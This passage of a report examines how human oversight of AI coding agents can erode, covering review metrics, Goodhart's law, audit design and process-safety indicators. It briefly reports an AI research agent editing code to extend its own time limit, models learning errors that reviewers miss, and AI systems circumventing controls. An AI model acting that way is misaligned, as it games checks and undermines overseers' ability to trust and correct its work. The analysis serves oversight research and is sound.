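| Review | How often and how quickly people review code, and how much they comment | Many comments contain no judgement |

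So far, they have collected data only for the last family, from the open-source projects where comments per thousand lines roughly halved. They warn that stable proxies are not evidence of good understanding, and that a change in one doesn't prove that understanding is poor. They would treat a change as a reason to look closer, and would compare the proxies with audit results to find out which ones predict failure. A trial with 22 audits and perhaps two failures could hardly show which ones do.

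### Evidence that understanding declines

The most direct evidence comes from *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 54 computer science students were asked to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew they would later be questioned about the code.

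Students who used the agent built better websites in less time but understood them less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Beginners with the agent wrote code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood less of it, so a manager could not have told the two groups apart by their work. However, half of the questions about understanding tested whether students remembered what was in their code. Students with the agent did worse on every type of question except the one about how the website would behave if the code changed, which is arguably the closest of the four to what an overseer needs to know.

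All the students then had to extend their websites without the agent. The agent's users did slightly better than the chatbot users overall, because they started with better code, but worse than chatbot users whose first websites were equally accurate. Balepur and colleagues attribute that gap to weaker understanding. However, the chatbot users who matched the agent's accuracy were probably the better programmers, and a 12-question quiz on their background can only partly correct for that. Over one session, weaker understanding did at most modest practical harm.

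Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

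The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user, so AI users had less practice fixing them. How people used the assistant also seems to matter. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. But participants chose their own approach, and the more capable ones may have chosen to ask about concepts. The experiment also covered only about an hour with a chat assistant, so it can't show what happens over years of work with agents.

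Evidence from medicine suggests that experienced people may lose skills after they start working with AI. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of those in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study did not randomise patients, so those examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas.

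Staff at AI companies have described losing understanding of their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an unnamed Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code now. The pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. Three remarks can't establish how common this is, and people can understand a system without reading its code, as managers of large software projects often have to. But none of the three had an obvious commercial reason to say what they did, and neither company publishes any measure of how well its staff understand agents' work.

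### Where the next evaluators come from

Companies will also need successors to the people who can evaluate AI work today. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Missing Junior Loop" for the risk that automating entry-level jobs also cuts a company's supply of future evaluators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a similar risk for people already in work, using the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may eventually stop noticing what they leave out.

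A shortage of evaluators would take years to appear. Suppose a company has 100 people who can evaluate agents' work, ten of them leave each year, and a junior takes five years to reach their level. If the company has always hired ten juniors a year, the number stays at 100. If it now hires only four a year, the number still stays at 100 for five years, because earlier recruits are still qualifying. It then falls by six a year and reaches 70 after ten years. Once the company notices the shortage, hiring more juniors will take another five years to help.

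A count of evaluators wouldn't show whether each one is learning less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the "stock-formation gap". Companies' monitoring tools record how people use their existing skills much more readily than whether newcomers are gaining them. According to the paper, though, current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

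AI might improve training. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to shorten the time it takes to master a job. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study compared only six doctors, so ordinary differences in ability could explain the result.

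A company could check how well its own recruits are learning to evaluate work by giving each year's intake similar evaluation tasks, without AI, after two years in the job. If scores don't fall while juniors do less routine work, either they didn't need that practice or something has replaced it. If scores fall, the company has about three years before those recruits are due to become its evaluators.

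## Telling earned trust from eroding oversight

When engineers review less of their agents' work, they may be managing their time well or neglecting their job. Suppose two teams both reviewed 90% of changes a year ago, when 5% of changes had a defect and reviewers caught 70% of the defects in the changes they reviewed. Both teams now review 60% of changes and find defects in 1.4% of those, so their review logs are identical. In the first team, only 2% of changes now have a defect, and reviewers still catch 70%. In the second, 5% still do, and reviewers catch only 28%. Both teams used to release about 19 defects per 1,000 changes. The first now releases about 12, and the second about 42.

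The first team has earned the right to review less, and the second team's oversight is eroding. A manager who treats the first team like the second will waste engineers' time on good work, and the opposite mistake may leave a growing number of defects unnoticed.

### The case for reading less

Review takes engineers' time and delays the work that depends on it. Most of that time is wasted if nearly all the work is sound, and reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If the same staff try to read a growing volume of changes, they have to read each one faster. Skipping the safest changes would let them read the rest properly.

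Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents' individual actions. It warns that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and argues that people should instead be able to intervene when it matters. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if customers accept this argument, but it is right that a mistake does less harm if people can undo it, although they have to notice it first.

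Compilers are a familiar precedent for earned trust. Few programmers read the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and this is not generally considered a lapse in oversight. If agents become as dependable as compilers, reading the code they write could seem equally pointless.

Programmers trust compilers for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI agents. A programming language has precise rules, so people can test whether a compiler follows them. Many people also use the same compiler, and when one of them reports a bug, the repair helps everyone. An agent's mistake may occur in only one piece of work, so other users are unlikely to catch it. AI companies also replace their models every few months, and a new model may make different mistakes.

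Agents also have more freedom than compilers in how they do a task. A compiler that cannot translate a program reports an error and stops. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observe that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action, because the agent decides how to pursue the goal. They give the example of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

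The analogy works best for tightly specified tasks. If an agent translates an old program into a new language, engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, so they may not need to read much of the new code. The analogy is weakest when the request leaves important decisions open, because a person then has to judge whether the agent decided well.

### When a review pays for itself

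A simple rule shows how good the work has to be before skipping review makes sense. Let L be the loss that the organisation avoids by catching a defect before release. With p and d again standing for the share of outputs with a defect and the detection probability, a review pays if

p × d × L > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 70% of defects, and each missed defect costs $2,000. If 5% of changes have a defect, a review saves $70 on average, which is more than it costs. At a defect rate of 1%, it saves only $14. Reviews break even at a defect rate of about 3.6%.

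The rule can also justify neglecting a review process that needs fixing. If 5% of changes still have a defect but tired reviewers catch only 40% of those defects, a review is worth $40, and a manager who follows the rule will stop paying for reviews. It would be better to find out why reviewers miss so much, since at their former catch rate each review would still be worth $70.

A small chance of a very large loss can justify reviews that the typical loss would not. Suppose one defect in 1,000 costs $10 million and the rest cost $2,000. The average loss is then about $12,000, and even at a defect rate of 1%, a review is worth $84. But a team that released 8,000 unreviewed changes a quarter would have a $10 million loss only about once every three years. A manager who estimated L from last year's losses would probably get $2,000 and stop the reviews.

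People can overlook such losses without being careless. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) models people who plan for different situations but can process only limited information. In the model, people are unprepared for a situation when it is improbable, the best response is unrelated to what works in normal times, and each person gains more from preparing if others prepare too. At least the first two conditions seem to fit busy reviewers, because disasters are rare and the habits that help with ordinary changes may not help reviewers recognise a disaster.

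However, expensive defects justify more review only if reviewers can find them. If reviewers in the example caught 10% of the $10 million defects, a review would be worth about $24. The team would do better to spend the money limiting the damage any one change can do.

The rule also deprives the team of its main source of information about p once it stops reviewing. Suppose the team correctly stops when the defect rate is 1%, and then a new model raises the rate to 5%. Compared with reviewing everything, the team now loses $20 per change, or $160,000 a quarter, until somebody notices. Users will report some of the defects, but possibly months later. Reviewing 400 randomly chosen changes a quarter would cost $20,000, and the team would expect to find about three defects at the old rate and 14 at the new one. The team therefore has good reason to keep reviewing a small random sample after it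 stops reviewing most changes.

### Calibrated trust and complacency

Research on how far people should rely on machines long predates coding agents. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much may fail to step in when it goes wrong. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed, and it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and lost their benefits by rejecting them.

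Trust can be right on average but fail to track differences in reliability, which Lee and See call poor resolution. For example, agents might introduce defects in 0.5% of documentation changes and 8% of payment changes. Engineers who skip reviewing 40% of each are reviewing too many documentation changes and too few payment changes, even if 40% is the right share to skip overall.

Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Review coverage measures only reliance. An engineer who approves a change without reading it because a deadline is near may not trust the agent at all. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, many developers said they often review less thoroughly than they want to, so their lighter reviews can't be a sign of earned trust.

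Even people who intend to keep watching an automated system may stop doing it well. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people follow an imperfect decision aid's wrong advice or miss problems it fails to flag.

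Code reviewers usually have their own work to do, so these conditions probably apply to them, although the studies predate coding agents. If so, reminding reviewers to be careful is unlikely to help much. Setting aside time only for review seems more promising.

Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. Earned trust and eroding oversight can therefore occur together, so a manager with good evidence that the agents have improved still has to check whether the reviewers have got worse.

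### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's autonomy study has some of the best data on how people's supervision changes with experience. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this share is over 40%. Interruptions also become more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops.)

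Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight. They seem to be moving from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. People who had stopped watching would be unlikely to interrupt more often, so the increase is evidence against pure complacency. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

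The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users check as much as new ones. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing to approve it, while a user who has switched off approvals has to interrupt. A full comparison would count refusals as well as interruptions. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% share applies to experienced users, they interrupt for context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

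Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they dislike. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such unusually heavy users may have been keener on automation from the start. To find out whether their supervision works, Anthropic would have to measure how often they interrupt the agent when it is making a mistake.

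### Two readings of falling corrections

Anthropic also reports that its own staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude steadily less often over the course of a year, even on the most complex and open-ended tasks, and presents this as evidence that Claude's code works. The autonomy study gives figures for part of this trend. From August to December 2025, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

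Suppose, for simplicity, that every intervention corrects one error, and that staff originally corrected 90% of errors.

| | Errors per session | Share corrected | Corrections per session | Errors left per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 6.0 | 90% | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| December, if Claude improved | 3.7 | 90% | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| December, if attention slipped | 6.0 | 55% | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Staff make the same number of corrections in both December rows, but in the last row they leave more than four times as many errors uncorrected as in August.

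The higher success rate doesn't show which row is more accurate, because a session with errors can count as a success if staff miss them.

Other evidence makes it very likely that Claude did improve. Anthropic gives each new model the same task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model while passing fixed correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and slipping human attention can't explain that gain. Staff may also have given Claude harder work over the year, in which case it improved more than the correction rate suggests. Some of the missing corrections may have been unhelpful, since people sometimes redirect an agent towards a worse approach.

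So the fall in corrections probably partly reflects better work, but the figures don't show how much. Anthropic could find out by having engineers carefully re-examine a random sample of past sessions for uncorrected errors. In the example, 30 sessions from December would contain about 11 such errors if Claude had improved and engineers were as attentive as before, and about 81 if engineers had become less attentive and Claude hadn't changed.

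### Tests that separate the explanations

Several measures should differ depending on whether an organisation reviews less because the work has improved or because its oversight is eroding.

| Measure | If trust is earned | If oversight is eroding |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Falls | Falls |
| Defects found per reviewed output | Falls | Falls |
| Share of seeded errors that reviewers catch | Stays about the same | Falls |
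| Defect rate in random deep audits | Stays the same or falls | Rises, unless better work offsets weaker checking |
| Review after a failure or a change of model | Rises until there is new evidence | Hardly changes |
| Work where review falls least | High-stakes work | No clear relation to stakes |
| Review of human-written work | Stays about the same | Often falls too |

Seeded errors would quickly distinguish the two teams at the start. Of 100 seeded errors in the changes they review, the first team should catch about 70 and the second about 28. Random deep audits of 300 released changes would find about three or four defects in the first team's work and 12 or 13 in the second's, if the auditors missed nothing.

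An organisation needs both random audits and seeded errors because better agents can offset weaker review. In the invented team from earlier, the agents improved while the reviewers got worse, and the share of changes released with a defect barely moved. Random audits would show almost no difference, but seeded errors would reveal that review had weakened and that the team was relying on better agents to make up for it.

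Trust based on evidence should also change when the evidence does. If a serious defect gets through, or the team switches to a new model, engineers should review more until they know how the agents now perform. After a defect, review should increase most for the kind of work that failed. If review rises briefly across all work, then returns to its old level before anyone has measured the agents' performance, the change looks more like alarm than reassessment.

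In Anthropic's study, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic attributes partly to users gradually building trust. But the increase could also be smooth if users gave agents more freedom out of habit, without reassessing each new model. Turn length also depends on the task and the model's speed, so it is a poor substitute for a record of how much people checked before and after each release.

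Under the inspection rule, review should decline least where defects cost the most. If a defect in a payment change costs $40,000 instead of $2,000, a review that catches 70% of defects saves $280 on average, even if only 1% of payment changes have a defect. The invented team does well on this measure because its engineers still read 90% of payment changes, compared with 58% of other changes. It would do worse if they had begun skimming the payment changes.

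The available data on real agents compare tasks by complexity, not by stakes. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. To explain the gap, Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. A simple task can have high stakes, so the gap doesn't prove that people are neglecting the riskiest work. But if trust in agents were well calibrated, people would probably be more involved in tasks where agents are more likely to fail, unless they were checking the finished work instead.

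Better agents are no reason to review human-written work less, so it makes a useful comparison. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, review coverage fell, but pull requests labelled as AI-authored were as likely to get a human review as comparable ones without the label. Some of those without the label may also have contained AI-written code. Even so, if reviewers had cut back because they trusted the agents, they should have cut back more on the agents' work. Each reviewer's load doubled over the same period, which better explains the fall.

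## What happens when oversight metrics become targets

The tests that distinguish earned trust from eroding oversight work best while nobody has a reason to influence the results. If the invented team's manager promises a bonus for 90% review coverage, coverage will probably reach 90%, but it may then be a much weaker measure of how well engineers check the agents' work.

A popular version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces the law to his 1975 paper on monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people try to use it for control.

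Donald Campbell, one of the founders of programme evaluation, added that the work itself can suffer. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". *Campbell's Law* recounts one of his examples, a police force judged by the share of crimes it solves. Officers may not record a complaint at all, or may record it only after they have solved the crime.

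### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. Regressional Goodhart arises because choosing the highest scores also selects for whatever else raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Suppose a company promotes the reviewers who write the most comments. Some write many because they are thorough, and others because they are wordy. If r is the share of the variation in comment counts that comes from thoroughness, then in a simple model

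expected extra comments due to thoroughness = r × extra comments written

If r is 50%, and a reviewer writes 40 more comments than average, probably only 20 of the extra comments are due to thoroughness. A company that allows for this can still use the count, at least until reviewers learn of the policy and start adding trivial remarks.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a measure beyond the range in which it used to track the goal. The invented team has caught a larger share of defects when its coverage was higher, but its engineers have never reviewed more than 4,800 changes in a quarter. If the manager now demands that they review all 8,000 in the same 800 hours, the time per change falls from ten minutes to six. The team currently catches 30% of all defects, so the quota helps only if engineers can catch more than 30% at six minutes per change. If they start approving changes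 without reading them, they will catch fewer.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing a measure too far is useless and "strong" when it does harm. The paper proves that harm is more likely if the measure can occasionally differ from the goal by a very large amount. Approval counts have this property, because one person can approve thousands of changes without reading any.

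Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. Suppose reviews of ten minutes or more catch 70% of defects and shorter ones catch 30%, because careful readers take longer. If a company then disables the approval button for the first ten minutes, some hasty reviewers may use the time to read, but others will open the change and answer their email. Review times go up, and the company can no longer use them to tell careful reviewers from idle ones.

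In adversarial Goodhart, the people who influence the measure have different goals from the manager. A team leader who earns a bonus for few incidents can prevent incidents or avoid reporting them. At three US nuclear power sites, a construction contractor's safety manager gave false or misleading information about more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, according to the trade publication ISHN. The contractor collected over $2.5 million in bonuses that depended partly on injury rates. The manager received a 78-month prison sentence, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013). The conviction followed a six-year investigation, so the favorable injury figures were a poor guide to safety for years.

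### Targets in the English health service

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined a much larger system. From 2001, the government published star ratings for organisations in England's National Health Service (NHS), based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs.

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004. According to official figures, 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported this. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, so gaming need not explain the whole gap.

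Other evidence of gaming is more direct. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third had "corrected" response times to meet the limit. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of admission. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

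In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures. Nobody audited the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine. Some of it probably was, since patient satisfaction with emergency departments also rose.

The ambulance data suggest a simple check for review records. Accurately recorded response times thin out gradually on either side of eight minutes, whereas "corrected" ones cluster just below it. A company that requires reviews to last at least ten minutes could look for a similar cluster just above ten minutes. A cluster would not prove that reviewers were idle, but it would show which reviews to examine.

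### A signature in 1.2 seconds

Token approval can be built into a process. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged tests that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A count of signatures would have suggested that doctors reviewed every denial.

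Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each but would take 20,000 hours at four minutes each, which helps explain why a company might prefer review to be a formality. Complaints would be a poor safeguard, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them.

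Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe how the company measured doctors who handled more complex cases. They found that a score on a monthly dashboard closely matched this formula:

score = (cases handled × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked

Cigna's dashboard allotted four minutes to each request to approve treatment in advance. The company told Debby Day, a doctor who checked nurses' work for errors, to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. A score of 70% would allow her about 5.7 minutes for each four-minute case. Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell her. Her manager had written that case volume was one factor in raises and bonuses. Cigna denies that doctors' pay depends on how long they spend on cases or how many they deny.

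Token approvals can also hide who is responsible. Passi and Singh warn that people who supervise AI agents without real control become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for failures they could not prevent.

### Selection without intent

Reviewers who approve work without reading it know what they are doing, but choosing AI systems by a measure can undermine that measure without anyone intending it. Suppose a company compares two coding agents by the share of their changes that pass review. For simplicity, suppose also that engineers review every change and never reject a sound one.

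| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a defect | 10% | 12% |
| Share of defects that reviewers catch | 70% | 40% |
| Changes that pass review | 93% | 95.2% |
| Changes that pass with a defect | 3% | 7.2% |

The company chooses agent B, which makes more errors than agent A and more than twice as many that reviewers miss. Nobody has cheated, and agent B need not be trying to deceive anyone. If the company repeats this choice with each new model, it will keep favouring models whose errors its reviewers miss.

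Training repeats such choices many more times. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains how this could produce longer answers that are no better. If informative answers tend to be long, an automatic judge may learn to reward length, and the model then learns to write longer answers. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, which suggests that a model can also learn to make errors that people find hard to see.

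This kind of failure is harder to uncover than gaming by staff. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing-home inspections in the United States and Australia, where inspectors nearly always get a useful tip-off from an employee. No employee could warn an inspector about agent B's hidden errors, because nobody knows about them.

AI systems may also manipulate a measure deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do this. But Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2025 report of AI systems circumventing controls, so a company can no longer safely assume that its models won't manipulate a measure.

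### Keeping warning measures out of training and pay

An organisation needs at least one measure that gets worse when oversight gets worse. If it trains an agent to pass deep audits, the agent will probably make fewer of the errors that auditors notice, which is a real improvement. But the audited defect rate will fall even if the errors that auditors miss become more common, so the audits no longer give a dependable warning.

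Audit results provide good examples of errors for training, so a company could use 200 of its 300 audits to improve the agent and reserve 100 for measurement. The smaller sample makes the estimated defect rate less precise. Two defects in 100 audits give a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 7%, compared with 0.7% to 4.3% for six in 300. Different auditors should also examine the reserved outputs, preferably by different methods, because an agent trained on one group's verdicts may learn to make errors that group misses.

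Using the reserved audits to choose which agent to release also creates some selection pressure. This pressure is much weaker than in training if there are only a few candidates, but it grows if the company keeps trying new versions until one scores well.

Pay gives people a similar reason to improve the result in any way they can. A team leader whose bonus depends on how many seeded errors reviewers catch might tell them what to look for, or ask for easier errors. Even without a bonus, people with something to hide can adapt to a measure they know about. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis showed that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the thresholds, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below them.

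### Remedies and their costs

A company can pair measures that are hard to improve at the same time. Reviewers who approve work without properly checking it raise coverage but catch a smaller share of the errors planted to test them. They could raise that share by objecting to everything, so the company also has to record how often they object to sound work. Someone has to prepare the planted errors and check the objections. Staff can still neglect whatever the company does not measure. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom in which measures that leave out important parts of the work do not prevent serious distortion, whether the company uses a few good measures or many poor ones.

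Unannounced random audits make it harder to prepare for a check. Bevan and Hood compare them to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are switched on. The audits take up experts' time and make oversight somewhat less open, because reviewers cannot know exactly what auditors will examine. The company can reduce this loss of openness by publishing the method in advance and the results afterwards.

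Rotating the test items stops reviewers from learning them and agents from training on them if the items leak. But new items take time to prepare. If each of 100 seeded errors takes an hour to create and check, replacing them all every quarter requires 400 hours a year. New items may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes results less comparable.

Organisations often supply the data used to judge them, a problem that independent measurement addresses. In England, ministers also benefited from good figures, so they had little reason to look for gaming. Soviet supervisors often tolerated gaming by factories because both depended on the same indicators. An AI company's auditors should therefore not report to the executive who wants to release the model. Outside auditors cost more, need access to confidential work and take longer to understand it. A cheaper supplement is to survey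 reviewers anonymously about how often they approve changes without reading them.

Reporting without penalty gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but it makes incident counts harder to interpret. Suppose a company has 40 incidents a year and staff report 10. After it promises not to punish people for incidents they report, there are 30 incidents and staff report 24. Reported incidents have more than doubled although safety has improved. The promise also lets some careless people escape punishment. The promise should not cover deliberate concealment, because then people would lose little by staying silent.

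### Whether people ignore measures without consequences

Managers may object that nobody acts on a measure unless something depends on it, and the English data support them. The eight-minute ambulance target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services met it for only about 40% of emergencies. After the target began to count towards star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%. By March 2003, almost no patients in England had officially waited over 12 months for planned hospital admission. In the other UK countries, which had no star ratings, the figures were 10% of those on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Gaming explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

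Accountability can also improve checking. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

A company can attach consequences to how managers respond to a measure instead of to its value. Carter and colleagues, whom Bevan and Hood quote, call most indicators "tin openers rather than dials", because they show where to investigate without giving the answer. If reviewers start to catch fewer seeded errors, the company could require their manager to explain why within two weeks and give the manager time and staff to find out. The company would penalize the manager for ignoring or hiding the decline, but not for the decline itself.

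This reduces the pressure on the measure but doesn't remove it, because an investigation takes time and may embarrass the manager. Some risks justify an automatic consequence. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits in which a failure would halt a release, giving teams a strong reason to prepare for the questions. A company that adopts such a rule should keep another measure, such as the anonymous survey, free of automatic consequences. If teams then pass nearly every audit while more reviewers admit to approving work unread, the company has reason to doubt the audits.

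## Leading and lagging indicators in process safety

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases at companies that handle dangerous materials. It is distinct from personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls that usually hurt one person at a time. These companies have long looked for measures that get worse before a disaster happens, and the industry distinguishes between leading and lagging indicators. A leading indicator measures the state of a safeguard, so it can change before harm occurs, while a lagging indicator counts harm or failure that has already occurred.

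### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into it without draining any. A gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. The liquid overflowed through relief valves into a vent stack of 1950s design, which had no flare to burn it off safely, and shot out of the top. The vapour caught fire, probably from an idling truck. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

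Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a visiting BP executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". The US formula for this rate is

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

which gives the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. Suppose a site with 2,000 workers cuts its injuries from 30 a year to 20 by preventing falls, while its relief valves rust. Its rate drops from 1.5 to 1.0. BP also counted a death the same as any other injury, so the rate would still be 1.0 if one of those 20 people had died.

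Meanwhile, the safeguards against major accidents were getting worse. Incidents in which material escaped from pipes or equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process safety actions that staff completed fell from 95% to 79%. The manager responsible said the share had fallen since BP removed it from its bonus formula in 2003, so removing a measure from pay can also do harm.

Some of the clearest warnings never reached managers. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in over three quarters of the tower's startups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for more than an hour. The refinery's computers recorded this, but operators did not report it and managers did not review the records. The same stack had also had eight earlier releases. BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents, and three were not in any of its databases.

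On the CSB's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine all five of its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which gave the company false confidence. Other companies had made the same mistake. The US workplace safety regulator had also made it to some extent, by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

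A lack of better information only partly explains the disaster. A survey of 1,080 employees had found widespread fear of a catastrophe, and a business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The CSB also blamed years of budget cuts, but a senior BP safety executive said the company's leaders had considered intervening further and decided against it because injury rates had improved. The injury rates therefore did harm by reassuring leaders, even though more relevant evidence was available.

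### Two indicators for each safeguard

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the country's chemical industry association had already been working on better measures after incidents at BP's Grangemouth site in Scotland in 2000. This work led to HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006). Its main idea is "dual assurance", in which a company tracks at least one leading and one lagging indicator for each critical safeguard.

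A company first lists what could go wrong, such as a tank failing because a part wears out. It then identifies the safeguard, here inspection and maintenance, and defines success as no critical equipment failing through wear. The lagging indicator is the number of such failures. The leading indicator could be the share of critical equipment that staff inspect on schedule. Senior managers, rather than the inspectors, decide how far this share can fall before they must be told.

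Tracking each safeguard is useful because several usually have to fail before a disaster happens. Suppose a plant has four independent safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. A dangerous fault then has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past them all. If neglect doubles each safeguard's failure rate to 20%, the chance rises sixteenfold, to one in 625. With 100 dangerous faults a year, the plant goes from an average of one disaster a century to one about every six years. It would still have an 85% chance of avoiding disaster in any given year, so a year's accident record probably wouldn't reveal the decline. But 100 tests of a single safeguard would find about 20 failures, up from about 10 before the neglect.

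In practice, the risk could grow even faster, because a cause such as a budget cut can weaken several safeguards at once and make them fail together.

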